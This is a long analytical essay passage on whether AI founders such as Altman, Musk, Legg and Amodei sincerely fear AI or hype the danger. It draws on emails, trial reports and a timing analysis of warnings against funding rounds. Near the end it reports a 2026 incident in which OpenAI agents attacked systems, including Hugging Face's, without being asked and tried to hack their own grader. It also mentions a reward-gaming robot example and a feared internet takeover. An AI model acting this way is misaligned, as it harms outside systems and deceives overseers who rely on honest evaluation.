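Altman was blunter than either of them. He began *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everybody. A machine might wipe people out without malice while pursuing an unrelated goal, he argued, because most goals could make use of resources that people need. He compared this to people washing bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill. Altman also recalled learning in Stanford's AI lab that programs often achieve their objectives in ways nobody predicted.

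In the second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked the United States and every other government to regulate the technology. He wanted companies to periodically show regulators their current capabilities, and suggested that beyond some point developers might have to work only on computers cut off from any network. He was not optimistic that these safeguards would prevent anything except accidents, and he thought the technology was probably decades away.

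This would be odd advertising for an AI lab, since it describes the technology as lethal, far off and in need of government inspectors. But the timing gives some reason for suspicion. Altman proposed in the same post that groups that complied with the rules should receive plenty of research funding, and by the end of the year he was helping to run OpenAI, which might have qualified. He thanked Amodei in particular for reading drafts, and Amodei joined OpenAI the following year. A founder already looking for researchers could have written these posts to attract them.

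The best evidence of how far Altman had got by then is an email he sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. It became an exhibit when Musk sued him, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and had decided that it almost certainly wasn't. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a nonprofit but with pay like a start-up's, and guessed that it could attract many of the fifty or so best researchers. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

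The email reads like an early approach, which makes it less likely that Altman was hiring in February, though he could have had the idea by then. In it, he privately gave one potential partner roughly the view he had already published. He also gave the defence that AI leaders now give in public, that others would build the technology anyway. They did not invent that argument later to answer critics, since Altman was already using it when he first suggested the lab, as a reason for him to have one.

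Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also feared AI, say on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book, that they spoke to Altman and Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI and told them the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They give no dates, and this is only their side of the story. If it is accurate, Altman and Musk accepted most of the argument for fearing AI but rejected the part that would have stopped them from building it. They may have rejected that part because they found it unconvincing or because it was inconvenient, and it is hard to tell which.

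### What the founders told each other

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many more of the founders' messages, which came out through the lawsuit and OpenAI's own publications. Some of them show the founders taking the danger seriously in private. In June 2015 Altman told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement". That November he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anybody released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and he proposed referring to the rule in researchers' contracts.

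In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in court documents sent Musk a critical essay from the blog Slate Star Codex. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) argued that publishing AI research could be disastrous if AI went very quickly from the level of a cow to far beyond human level. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and later its chief scientist, agreed. He wrote that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, and Musk replied "Yup".

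The same email also shows how recruitment shaped what the founders told the public. Sutskever thought that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and the founders were then giving interviews in praise of openness. They did not entirely hide their reservations about sharing everything. Two months later, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, proposed telling a Wired fact-checker that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

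An email that Altman sent on 24 June 2015 is more useful to critics. He and Musk had evidently been discussing a "regulation letter", and Altman suggested waiting to release it until the lab was under way. He could then say that, now they were doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. Musk agreed. So Altman was planning when a call for safety rules would look best beside his own project, before the project had a name. This is some evidence for the hype explanation, because someone exaggerating the danger would plan this way. But someone who sincerely wanted regulation would also want to release the letter when it would have the most effect, and Altman expected more people to support it later.

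The drafts of OpenAI's launch announcement are evidence against the claim that the warnings were a sales pitch, at least to recruits. On 8 December 2015 Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", and the two exchanged versions of the opening paragraphs, which they expected the press to quote. Neither version mentions extinction or any danger from the machines themselves. Both instead make idealistic promises to benefit humanity, be free of financial obligations and keep AI out of the hands of a few. The published announcement did acknowledge, further down, that human-level AI could damage society if people built or used it incorrectly.

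The clearest hype in the correspondence is about money. Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion funding commitment because a figure like $100 million would sound "hopeless" compared to what Google and Facebook were spending. He assured Brockman that the commitment was real and that he would cover whatever others did not. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he gave roughly $38 million.

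Much of the private fear was about who would control AI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was arguing for higher salaries at the time, so he had a reason to be dramatic even in private. According to the index of trial exhibits at Tech Emails, he wrote in December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, that humanity's future was unfortunately "in the hands of Demis" (Hassabis). The founders plainly believed that AI would become enormously powerful, since people don't usually worry this much about a rival's product if they expect it to be useless. Their emails are weaker evidence that they believed it might kill everyone.

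In a September 2017 message, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the structure he wanted would let him become the dictator. They told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, which was why they hadn't objected earlier to Musk's demand for control. Two people who apparently believed in the danger were describing how money had kept them from acting on that belief, and private papers are unlikely to contain much more direct evidence that interests influence sincere people.

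### What the trial added

Musk's case against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, but the court never examined whether the founders' fears were genuine. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want a debate over AI's dangers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that in May the jury found Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims.

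Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all". Fortune (2026) reported that he traced OpenAI's origin to an argument in which Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, called him a "specieist". ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) adds that Musk said he had tried to warn President Obama when AI was not yet good enough to seem frightening. Testifying under oath makes lying riskier, but it would be hard to prove that Musk was lying about his own fears. He also needed the jury to believe that OpenAI had betrayed a mission to protect humanity, and he owned a competitor. Lovely reports that several independent sources describe Page dismissing efforts to prevent extinction in similar terms, which gives some support to Musk's account of Page.

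Altman testified mainly about control. He said the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Bloomberg reports that he described a "hair-raising" moment when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and Musk said maybe it should pass to his children.

The published founding emails of 2015 and 2016 contain no message in which Altman laughs at the danger or calls it a good pitch. This absence may be more informative than what the lawsuit did turn up, because Musk's lawyers were trying to show that Altman was dishonest and would have found such an email very useful. They opened their cross-examination by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. Some passages remain blacked out, both sides chose which messages to use, and careful people say such things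 aloud rather than in writing. Even so, the absence makes it less likely that OpenAI's founders privately scorned the warnings they gave. It does little to rule out that they believed the warnings because it suited them.

### Amodei's milder paper

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei wrote with five other researchers in 2016, shows that he worked on safety long before he had a safety-minded company to promote, since Anthropic did not exist until 2021. But the paper is barely a warning of catastrophe. It deals with accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed systems, and its running example is a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or cover up a mess to earn the reward for not seeing one. The paper says that discussing accidents does not require extreme scenarios, and that invoking them could make the discussion needlessly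 speculative.

He already knew about the extreme scenarios. He had read drafts of Altman's posts the year before, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they spoke with him before he joined OpenAI and advised against his push to build ever larger systems. He may have played down his fears to win over sceptical colleagues in machine learning, or he may have been less worried then. He gave his 25% estimate in 2025. A critic can fairly point out that his public alarm grew along with his stake, as one would expect if he believed what suited him. But AI also improved enormously in those nine years, and someone with no stake might have become more alarmed too. His record is therefore weaker evidence about his sincerity than Legg's or Musk's is about theirs.

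### An idea older than the companies

The early record rules out the claim that AI companies invented the danger to sell a product. Legg's thesis predates every frontier lab, and he did not present the idea as his own. He quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first such machine the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Legg's quotation stops before that condition. Legg also named Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the astronomer Martin Rees and the computer scientist Bill Joy among those who had spoken or written about the dangers.

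The companies did not invent this fear, but they can still exploit it. The warnings from 2008 and 2015 don't rule out that leaders now repeat it because it has become useful, or that they carefully choose when and to whom they repeat it.

The early statements were also not fully independent. Musk recommended Bostrom's book, and Altman praised it in his first post. Amodei read Altman's drafts, and Altman and Musk founded a company together. Together, the statements are evidence that a small, closely connected group took the danger seriously before most of them could profit from it.

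Lovely, who has reported on these companies for years, would bet that what the founders said a decade ago was close to what they really thought. That seems right for Legg and Musk, and likely for Altman. But a person's beliefs and public statements can change independently. By November 2023 Altman was saying he did not think everyone would go extinct, and nobody can tell from a 2015 blog post whether he had changed his mind or only what he said publicly.

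## Belief in powerful AI as a cause of both companies and warnings

If Legg, Musk and Altman already feared AI, it is odd that they went on to start AI companies. The hype explanation resolves this by treating the warnings as a way to promote the companies. A rival explanation is that the same belief led to both the companies and the warnings. People who think AGI is near and will be enormously powerful have more reason than others both to build it and to fear it.

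### One belief, two effects

On this account, belief in powerful AI makes a person more likely both to found a lab and to warn of catastrophe, but founding a lab has no effect of its own on warning. Similarly, people who own ice axes probably talk about avalanches more than most because they climb mountains, not because they own an axe. Under deliberate exaggeration, the company's needs produce the warning directly, while under convenient belief, those needs first change what the founder thinks. All three explanations would lead lab founders to warn more than other people, so that pattern alone can't show which is right.

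A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Of 1,000 technologists, 100 hold the belief. Of these believers, 10% start labs and 60% warn of catastrophe, at the same rate whether or not they start a lab. Of the other 900, 1% start labs, perhaps because the business looks profitable, and none warn.

| | Founders | Founders who warn | Non-founders | Non-founders who warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
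| Believers (100) | 10 | 6 | 90 | 54 |
| Everyone else (900) | 9 | 0 | 891 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 6 (about 32%) | 981 | 54 (about 5.5%) |

Founders are nearly six times as likely to warn as non-founders, but only because more than half of founders believe in powerful AI, compared with about 9% of everyone else. Founding a lab changed nobody's behaviour, and believers warn at the same rate whether or not they have a lab.

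So the useful comparison is between founders and people who share their beliefs but have no company. If 90% of believing founders warned and 60% of other believers did, having a company would seem to make people more likely to warn. The example also implies that most warnings should come from people with no lab to promote, who make up 54 of the 60 people who warn.

### Why the founders built what they feared

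Shane Legg came to believe in powerful AI about nine years before founding DeepMind. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed this belief around 2001, after Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this would make it more and more rewarding to find learning methods that could use them, and that in the 2020s people would be able to train a model on more data than a human takes in over a lifetime. He came to expect AGI by about 2028. In 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was once again leaving his forecast unchanged. He gave Patel much the same forecast more than a decade later, even though founding DeepMind and selling it to Google had changed his interests a great deal.

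His co-founder Demis Hassabis hoped to address the danger by gathering the best AI developers into a single team, in a secluded research centre like that of the Manhattan Project, where they would have had nobody to race against. A *Book review* on LessWrong of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, describes this plan. Hassabis also wanted to understand reality better than Newton and Einstein had.

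The founding of OpenAI ended any hope of a single team building AI. Altman wanted to start it because, as he told Musk in 2015, somebody would build AI anyway and it had better not be Google. Musk's reason was his argument with Larry Page. Musk testified that Page had predicted AI would bring utopia and did not seem to take the risks seriously (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk dated this conversation to 2015, but according to Walter Isaacson, as reported in Fortune (2023), the two argued at Musk's birthday party in 2013, and Musk then urged Hassabis not to let Google buy DeepMind. They may have had the argument more than once.

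Altman expressed both effects of the belief in one sentence. In June 2015, according to Obsolete, he said publicly that AI would probably destroy the world, but that people would build some "great companies" first. This may have been a joke, and a critic could fairly call it cynical. But it suggests that he feared AI before he had an AI company.

Two of his co-founders linked belief and fear more seriously. In a September 2017 message to Musk and Altman, which Internal Tech Emails reproduces, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman criticised AI experts who dismissed safety "because they don't really believe that they'll build AGI". They admitted that they themselves had not thought seriously about what it would mean for one person to control AGI, because planning for success had seemed so hubristic. It seems that even founders can believe in AGI firmly enough to start a lab without thinking through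 the consequences.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company was founded because it believed AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and was not confident that this would go well. Its argument for building AI is that safety researchers need the most capable models, because some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will also need them to prove it.

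Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, calls the company's position "peculiar" and its strategy "a calculated bet". Business Today (2026) explains this strategy as the familiar argument that less cautious rivals would lead if Anthropic held back. Altman made a similar argument in 2015, and his company, OpenAI, is now one of Anthropic's rivals.

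The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs, in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, that the people building AI think somebody else will if they don't, that they want to make a great deal of money, and that a few of them would like AI to replace humanity. He thought the leaders were desperate for something to stop the race but generally didn't believe anything could. He rejected the idea that talk of extinction is a corporate stunt, because the concern is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. He allowed, though, that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

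Curiosity can also lead people to build AI they fear. Geoffrey Hinton once told Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The *Book review* takes this exchange from Mallaby. Evidently, a person can fear AI and still want to build it without using that fear to sell it.

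### Believers with no company

Hinton, who left Google in 2023, now warns of extinction and has no AI company to promote. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, resisted offers from the big technology firms and in 2023 became one of the most prominent people giving the same warning. In Obsolete, Lovely suggests listening to people like him if the chief executives seem too conflicted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began warning before any frontier lab existed, puts the chance of catastrophe close to 100% and wants governments to ban frontier development, which would destroy the business of every company whose leaders the critics accuse of hype.

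These three roughly match the believing non-founders in the example, and they sound at least as alarmed as the founders. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, is a weaker case because he may still own shares.

People outside the companies can also profit from warnings. A frightening subject attracts grants, invitations and readers, and Yudkowsky has a book to sell and works for a nonprofit that depends on donors who share his fears. But these rewards are fairly recent. Legg told Patel that DeepMind's first safety hire, in about 2013, had already published on the subject but would take the job only part-time, because he was afraid that giving up his other research would damage his career. Yudkowsky was warning people when the subject was still professionally embarrassing. Hinton and Bengio spoke up later, when it was more respectable, but they were already among the most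 famous people in the field and did not need the attention.

The outsiders show that people can come to fear AI without owning any of it, but we can't learn from them how a particular founder came to fear it. The table would be the same if all six founders who warn in the example were lying and all 54 outsiders were sincere.

### Believers who are not afraid

By most accounts, Larry Page expects AI to become as powerful as Musk expects it to. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing passionately that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that people would be wrong to restrain it. A Wall Street Journal essay, summarised in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, begins with this conversation and describes other influential people in AI who are untroubled by the thought of machines pushing humanity aside. Lovely's sources told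 him that Page thinks AI could kill everyone and doesn't seem to care.

Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) discusses Page alongside the effective accelerationists, a movement that celebrates technological progress as inevitable. Business Insider had reported that the movement's followers do not care whether AI replaces people. All the evidence about Page is second-hand, and some of it comes from Musk, who had fallen out with him.

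If the reports are accurate, belief in powerful AI is not enough to make a person warn about it. The person must also think that things could go badly, and care if they do. The example allows for this, since 40% of its believers say nothing. Page's case also counts a little against the sales version. He helped to control the company that bought DeepMind, so he had something to gain from making AI sound formidable, but he apparently told worried people that their concern was sentimental. But Google was already very rich and needed the publicity less than a start-up would.

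### How convenient belief could look the same

Every number in the table could also arise if founders adopted the belief because it was convenient. Suppose 19 people found labs for ordinary business reasons, and about 9% of technologists hold the belief. About two of the 19 would then hold it at the start. If running a lab gradually persuaded another eight, ten founders would hold it, and six of them would warn. A count at the end would give the same totals as before, because the two explanations differ only in whether the belief or the company came first.

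For Legg and Musk, the early statements show that the belief came first. There is less evidence about Dario Amodei, but Legg told Patel that he had known Amodei since about 2005 and that they had talked on and off about AGI safety. Legg did not say when those talks began, but if they began early, Amodei's concern is much older than his cautious 2016 paper.

The founders also believe that careful people like themselves should build AI. This belief deserves more suspicion, because founders gain little from thinking that AI is dangerous in everybody's hands, including their own, but a great deal from thinking that it is dangerous in other people's, which turns their ambition into a duty. Hassabis hoped for a single team when DeepMind was the obvious place for it. Musk tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity. The *Book review* points out how strange his old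 fear of a big corporation controlling AI looks now that he has merged his own AI company into a trillion-dollar conglomerate. None of these people concluded from their fear of AI that somebody else should run the project.

Anthropic's plan also gives it a reason to build large models however hard AI safety turns out to be. *Core views* considers three possibilities. If safety is easy, the company's work will help to bring the benefits of AI sooner. If safety is hard but achievable, the company will look for methods that work. If safety is impossible, it will collect the evidence, raise the alarm and perhaps join an effort to halt AI progress. This reasoning may be right, but it is also what one would expect from clever people who wanted to build large models. Anthropic partly acknowledges this, writing that its expectation of rapid progress may be mistaken and that "perhaps we're biased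 by our work on AI development".

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) goes further and argues that investment sustains the belief itself. On this account, the promises of AGI are too far off for anyone to check, so a shared conviction "not unlike faith" keeps the money coming, and talk of existential risk lets the leaders appear as ethical guardians of the future. None of this requires anyone to lie. But the paper examines statements by people who promote AGI without comparing them to statements by people who have no stake in it. It also suggests that shifting forecasts of AGI often reflect funding cycles, but the forecasts it cites include Legg's from 2011, the one that did not change.

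### What would tell them apart

The founders' estimates of the danger are some evidence against exaggeration. A founder who exaggerates should give a higher figure than an outsider with the same beliefs, but Musk's range of 10% to 20% is the same as Hinton's, and Amodei's 25% is far lower than Yudkowsky's figure.

A moderate estimate of the risk of catastrophe is the most convenient one for a founder to believe. If the risk were close to zero, the world would have no special need for a careful lab, and if it were close to 100%, even a careful lab would be unjustified. Anything in between makes the founder important. But sincere founders would also tend to give moderate estimates, because people who think catastrophe is nearly certain do not usually found labs. Hinton has no lab and also gives a moderate estimate, so such an estimate is not suspicious in itself.

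Following the same people as their interests change would be more informative. A fear that grows after someone founds a lab and fades after they sell it is probably either shaped by self-interest or insincere, while one that stays constant throughout is probably neither. Researchers would have to account for frightened employees being the most likely to leave, which would make former employees look more worried than their colleagues even if leaving changed nobody's opinion.

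Another test would be to ask founders in advance what would persuade them that their lab was doing harm, and then see whether they acted on it. When Patel suggested that safety-minded labs might have mainly sped up AI, Legg conceded that DeepMind had accelerated capabilities. He added that much of this would have happened before too long anyway, and that he found it very hard to reason about what the world would have been like without DeepMind. The concession speaks well of his honesty. But if nobody can work out whether the lab made things worse, no finding is likely to persuade its founders to stop, and a convenient belief could survive indefinitely.

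### What people say in private

Lovely tried a more direct approach in about 2023 by asking an employee of one of the leading labs whether the major founders took the risk of extinction seriously. The employee said they had discussed it at length with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings", and that it was usually "quite a genuine concern". The employee did not think hype or regulatory capture was much of a motive. Lovely says this matches his experience of reporting on the industry.

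The employee apparently heard the founders talk in private, where one would expect an exaggerator to relax. But this is one person, whom Lovely does not name and who works at one of the companies in question. Readers can't check who "everyone relevant" was, and a founder who exaggerated in public might well do the same in front of staff who had joined because they believed the warnings. The word "usually" also leaves room for exceptions. Suppose an employee had an 80% chance of giving this answer if the founders were sincere, and a 50% chance if they were not, out of loyalty or because the founders had fooled them too. The likelihood ratio would be 1.6, which would raise a 50% estimate of sincerity to about 62%.

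In a comment exchange on Obsolete that supports the critics, Lovely agreed with a reader that small labs may find talk of extinction useful for attracting talent and attention, until they grow large and ordinary corporate pressures take over. Another reader argued against the critics that worried people keep leaving to start rival labs, which adds to the competition the warnings are supposedly meant to suppress.

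Cal Newport, a critic of the labs, has heard much the same as Lovely from his own sources. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he accepts that OpenAI's plans to sell shares may have encouraged some of its reckless experiments. But the more he talks to people connected to the companies, the more he thinks that commitment to futurist ideas drives their irresponsible behaviour. This conclusion helps his argument that the government should intervene because the labs are too strange to act reasonably, since sincere zealots support that case better than cynics would. His sources may also include some of the people Lovely spoke to, or their friends, in which case the two reports are little more than one piece of evidence.

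## Timing of warnings against fundraising, launches and legislation

Outsiders rarely hear what founders say in private, but anyone can look up when a leader gave a warning and what the company was doing that month. Critics often point out that a company was raising money when its chief executive said something frightening, and they treat the coincidence as evidence of hype. It is weak evidence for companies as busy as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the two would coincide by chance most of the time.

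### Why coincidences are easy to find

Any test of timing needs an event window, the period around an event in which a statement counts as coinciding with it. Suppose a critic allows 30 days on each side of every funding round, product launch and important vote. Each window then lasts 61 days, including the day of the event. Six evenly spaced events in a year would cover 6 × 61 = 366 days, so every warning the chief executive gives would coincide with one of them. This would be true whether or not the warnings are hype, so the coincidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way.

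With seven days counted on each side, six events cover 90 days, about a quarter of the year. If the chief executive gives eight warnings on random dates, about two will fall in a window by chance, and five or more will do so only about 2.6% of the time. Five warnings in the windows would be fairly good evidence that the timing wasn't just chance. But the critic can't then count other kinds of event as well, because six rounds, six launches and six votes could cover 270 days in total, and about six of the eight warnings would then fall in a window by chance.

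In a fair test, researchers would first list leaders' statements by a rule that ignores the events, such as including every essay a leader publishes, every appearance before a legislature and every open letter the leader signs. Readers who didn't know the dates would then sort the statements into alarming and hopeful. The researchers would list the events only after that, again by a fixed rule, and choose a window to suit the version of the charge they were testing, such as only the days before a funding round for warnings aimed at investors. A computer would then move the statements to random dates, count how many fell within the window around an event, and repeat this several thousand times. If the real count were higher than nearly all the shuffled counts, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the timing.

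Both statements and events have become much more frequent since 2019, so shuffling statements across all the years can make chance overlaps look meaningful. Suppose a company had six rounds and eight warnings in 2026 and none of either in the previous seven years. If the computer scatters the warnings over all eight years, the 90 days of windows cover only 3% of the total, and at least two hits would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. If it scatters them over 2026 alone, two hits is the number expected by chance. The computer should therefore keep each statement in its own year.

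Another method is to keep the date of each statement and shuffle the labels "alarming" and "hopeful" among the statements. This tests whether alarming statements fall closer to fundraising than hopeful ones do, and it accounts for executives making more statements of both kinds when their companies are in the news.

Nobody seems to have published a study of this kind on AI executives. Belsunces Gonçalves's paper on AGI hype, described in the last section, suggests that forecasts of AGI follow funding cycles, but it offers no count to support this. The argument about timing has so far relied on examples.

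### Statements and events since 2019

The table sets some of the best-known statements by Altman and Amodei beside the larger events around them.

| Date | Statement | Tone | Events nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Altman says OpenAI could capture an immense share of all future wealth if it builds AGI | Hopeful | OpenAI holds back its full GPT-2 model in February; Microsoft invests $1 billion in July |
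| March 2021 | Altman predicts in *Moore's Law for Everything* that AI will create enormous wealth | Hopeful | Anthropic, newly founded, raises $124 million in May |
| January 2023 | Altman says the bad case is "lights out for all of us" | Alarming | Microsoft announces a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI on 23 January |
| 24 February 2023 | Altman writes in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that OpenAI will act as if the risks are existential | Alarming | OpenAI releases GPT-4 on 14 March |
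| 16 May 2023 | Altman tells US senators that AI could go badly wrong | Alarming | The Senate hearing itself |
| 30 May 2023 | Both men sign the extinction statement | Alarming | Anthropic announces $450 million on 23 May; the European Parliament votes on the AI Act on 14 June |
| 25 July 2023 | Amodei tells US senators that AI may soon help people make biological weapons | Alarming | The Senate hearing itself; Amazon promises Anthropic up to $4 billion on 25 September |
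| November 2023 | Altman says he doesn't think everyone will go extinct | Hopeful | OpenAI dismisses and rehires him the same month |
| January 2024 | Altman says at Davos that AGI will change the world less than people think | Hopeful | OpenAI opens a store for customised chatbots |
| 23 September 2024 | Altman publishes *The Intelligence Age* | Hopeful | California's governor vetoes an AI safety bill on 29 September; OpenAI raises $6.6 billion on 2 October |
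| 11 October 2024 | Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace* | Hopeful | Amazon promises Anthropic another $4 billion on 22 November |
| 10 June 2025 | Altman publishes *The Gentle Singularity* | Hopeful | OpenAI announced $40 billion on 31 March; Congress is debating a ban on state AI laws |
| September 2025 | Amodei gives a 25% chance of things going very badly | Alarming | Anthropic raises $13 billion on 2 September; California enacts a law on frontier AI on 29 September |
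| 26 January 2026 | Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology* | Alarming | Anthropic raises $30 billion on 12 February |
| June 2026 | Amodei publishes *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Policy proposals | Anthropic raises money in May and submits a draft prospectus on 1 June |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* and Altman agrees | Alarming | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra on 3 September; Anthropic files its prospectus on 26 October |
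| 30 November 2026 | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Alarming | Anthropic's shares start trading on 19 November; a new Congress sits in January |

The result of this comparison depends heavily on how many days before a funding round are counted. Two of the nine alarming statements came in the 30 days before a large round for the speaker's own company (Altman's in January 2023 and Amodei's in January 2026), as did one of the seven hopeful ones, *The Intelligence Age*. On that count, alarm seems slightly more closely tied to fundraising than optimism. With a 60-day window, *Machines of Loving Grace* also counts, and optimism seems more closely tied, by two in seven to two in nine. A critic and a defender could each choose the window that suited them, but the numbers are too small to support either. Nor is this a proper test, because anyone who picks famous statements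 already knows what happened around them.

The speakers did not choose all of these dates. Senate committees schedule hearings, so testimony always coincides with legislative activity, and the Center for AI Safety decided when to publish the extinction statement. Essays are better evidence of deliberate timing because leaders can post them whenever they like.

Announcement dates are also a rough guide to when a company was raising money. A large round takes weeks or months to negotiate, and investors have usually settled most of the terms before it is announced. Amodei's January 2026 essay came 17 days before the announcement of a $30 billion round, probably too late to have persuaded many of the investors. A better test would use the date the company first approached investors, but outsiders seldom know it.

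### How Altman and Amodei changed their tone

In May 2023 Altman warned senators about AI and signed a statement about extinction. By that November he said he did not expect extinction, and two months later he told business leaders at Davos that AGI would matter less than they thought. Nine days before OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, he published *The Intelligence Age*, in which he wrote that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away and that the future would be extraordinarily bright. He said little about danger beyond disruption to jobs, and a good deal about the chips and energy that AI would need.

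Altman grew calmer as OpenAI acquired a mass-market product and large corporate customers, which is roughly what we would expect if his beliefs were shaped by what was convenient. The change fits less well with critics' usual claim that the warnings are a sales tactic, because he dropped the frightening pitch just when he had most to sell. It fits quite well with the looser charge that he says whatever suits the company at the time. Several years of releasing models without a disaster may also have reassured him.

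Amodei's record is less consistent. He warned senators about biological weapons in 2023, and the next year he wrote *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on how AI might cure diseases and lift countries out of poverty. In it he gave reasons for having mostly talked about risks until then. One was that the benefits would largely arrive anyway, while people could still do something about the risks. Another was that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk up the benefits. Critics can use the second reason, because it shows that he had thought about which kind of talk makes a company more believable. By January 2026 he had returned to the dangers with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which is mostly about losing control of AI, its use by terrorists and dictators, and its possible effects on work.

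In autumn 2024, OpenAI's funding round came nine days after a hopeful essay, and Amazon's second investment in Anthropic came six weeks after another. Defenders of the labs can cite this as evidence that optimism, not alarm, accompanied the money. The pattern did not hold in 2026, when Anthropic raised $30 billion soon after an alarming essay and then called for a slowdown as it moved toward a stock market listing. Since investors gave Anthropic money after both kinds of essay, it is doubtful that either kind did much to persuade them.

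Amodei has changed his mind about slowing AI down. He writes in the September 2026 essay that a pause made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling them. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks pausing to study today's models would be worthwhile. The change also fits Anthropic's commercial interests. In 2023 Anthropic was a small company trying to catch up with OpenAI, and a pause would have hurt it. By 2026 it had the larger revenue, and a pause might have protected its lead. Both explanations fit the timing, but if Anthropic fell clearly behind and Amodei still wanted everyone to slow down, that would favor his explanation over the commercial one.

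### The autumn of 2026

The events that led to the essay began in the summer, when a swarm of agents from OpenAI, a rival, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. These included the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading their work. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which soon began to win business customers.

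On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training new models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he objected that the companies' safety work could not withstand competition, not that it was fake, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence.

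Anthropic is unlikely to have arranged this exchange to advertise its product through fear. In resigning, Coxon accused the company of irresponsibility, and Hubinger conceded in reply that the company did not know how to solve the problem it was founded to solve. The thread reached 169 million views, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), which takes its title from Amodei's response. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

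Altman also told staff that week that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work. On Friday 11 September he told Fortune that the company would not go public in 2026 because, with everything happening in safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment". Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, recalls that the New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay. A main consideration then was the public offering of Musk's SpaceX, whose share price had jumped and then fallen sharply. Markets were still unsettled in September. Altman may well have been worried about safety, but OpenAI had already been close to deciding on a delay for other reasons.

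Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. His stated reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same access as employees, and asked companies and then governments to agree on further limits.

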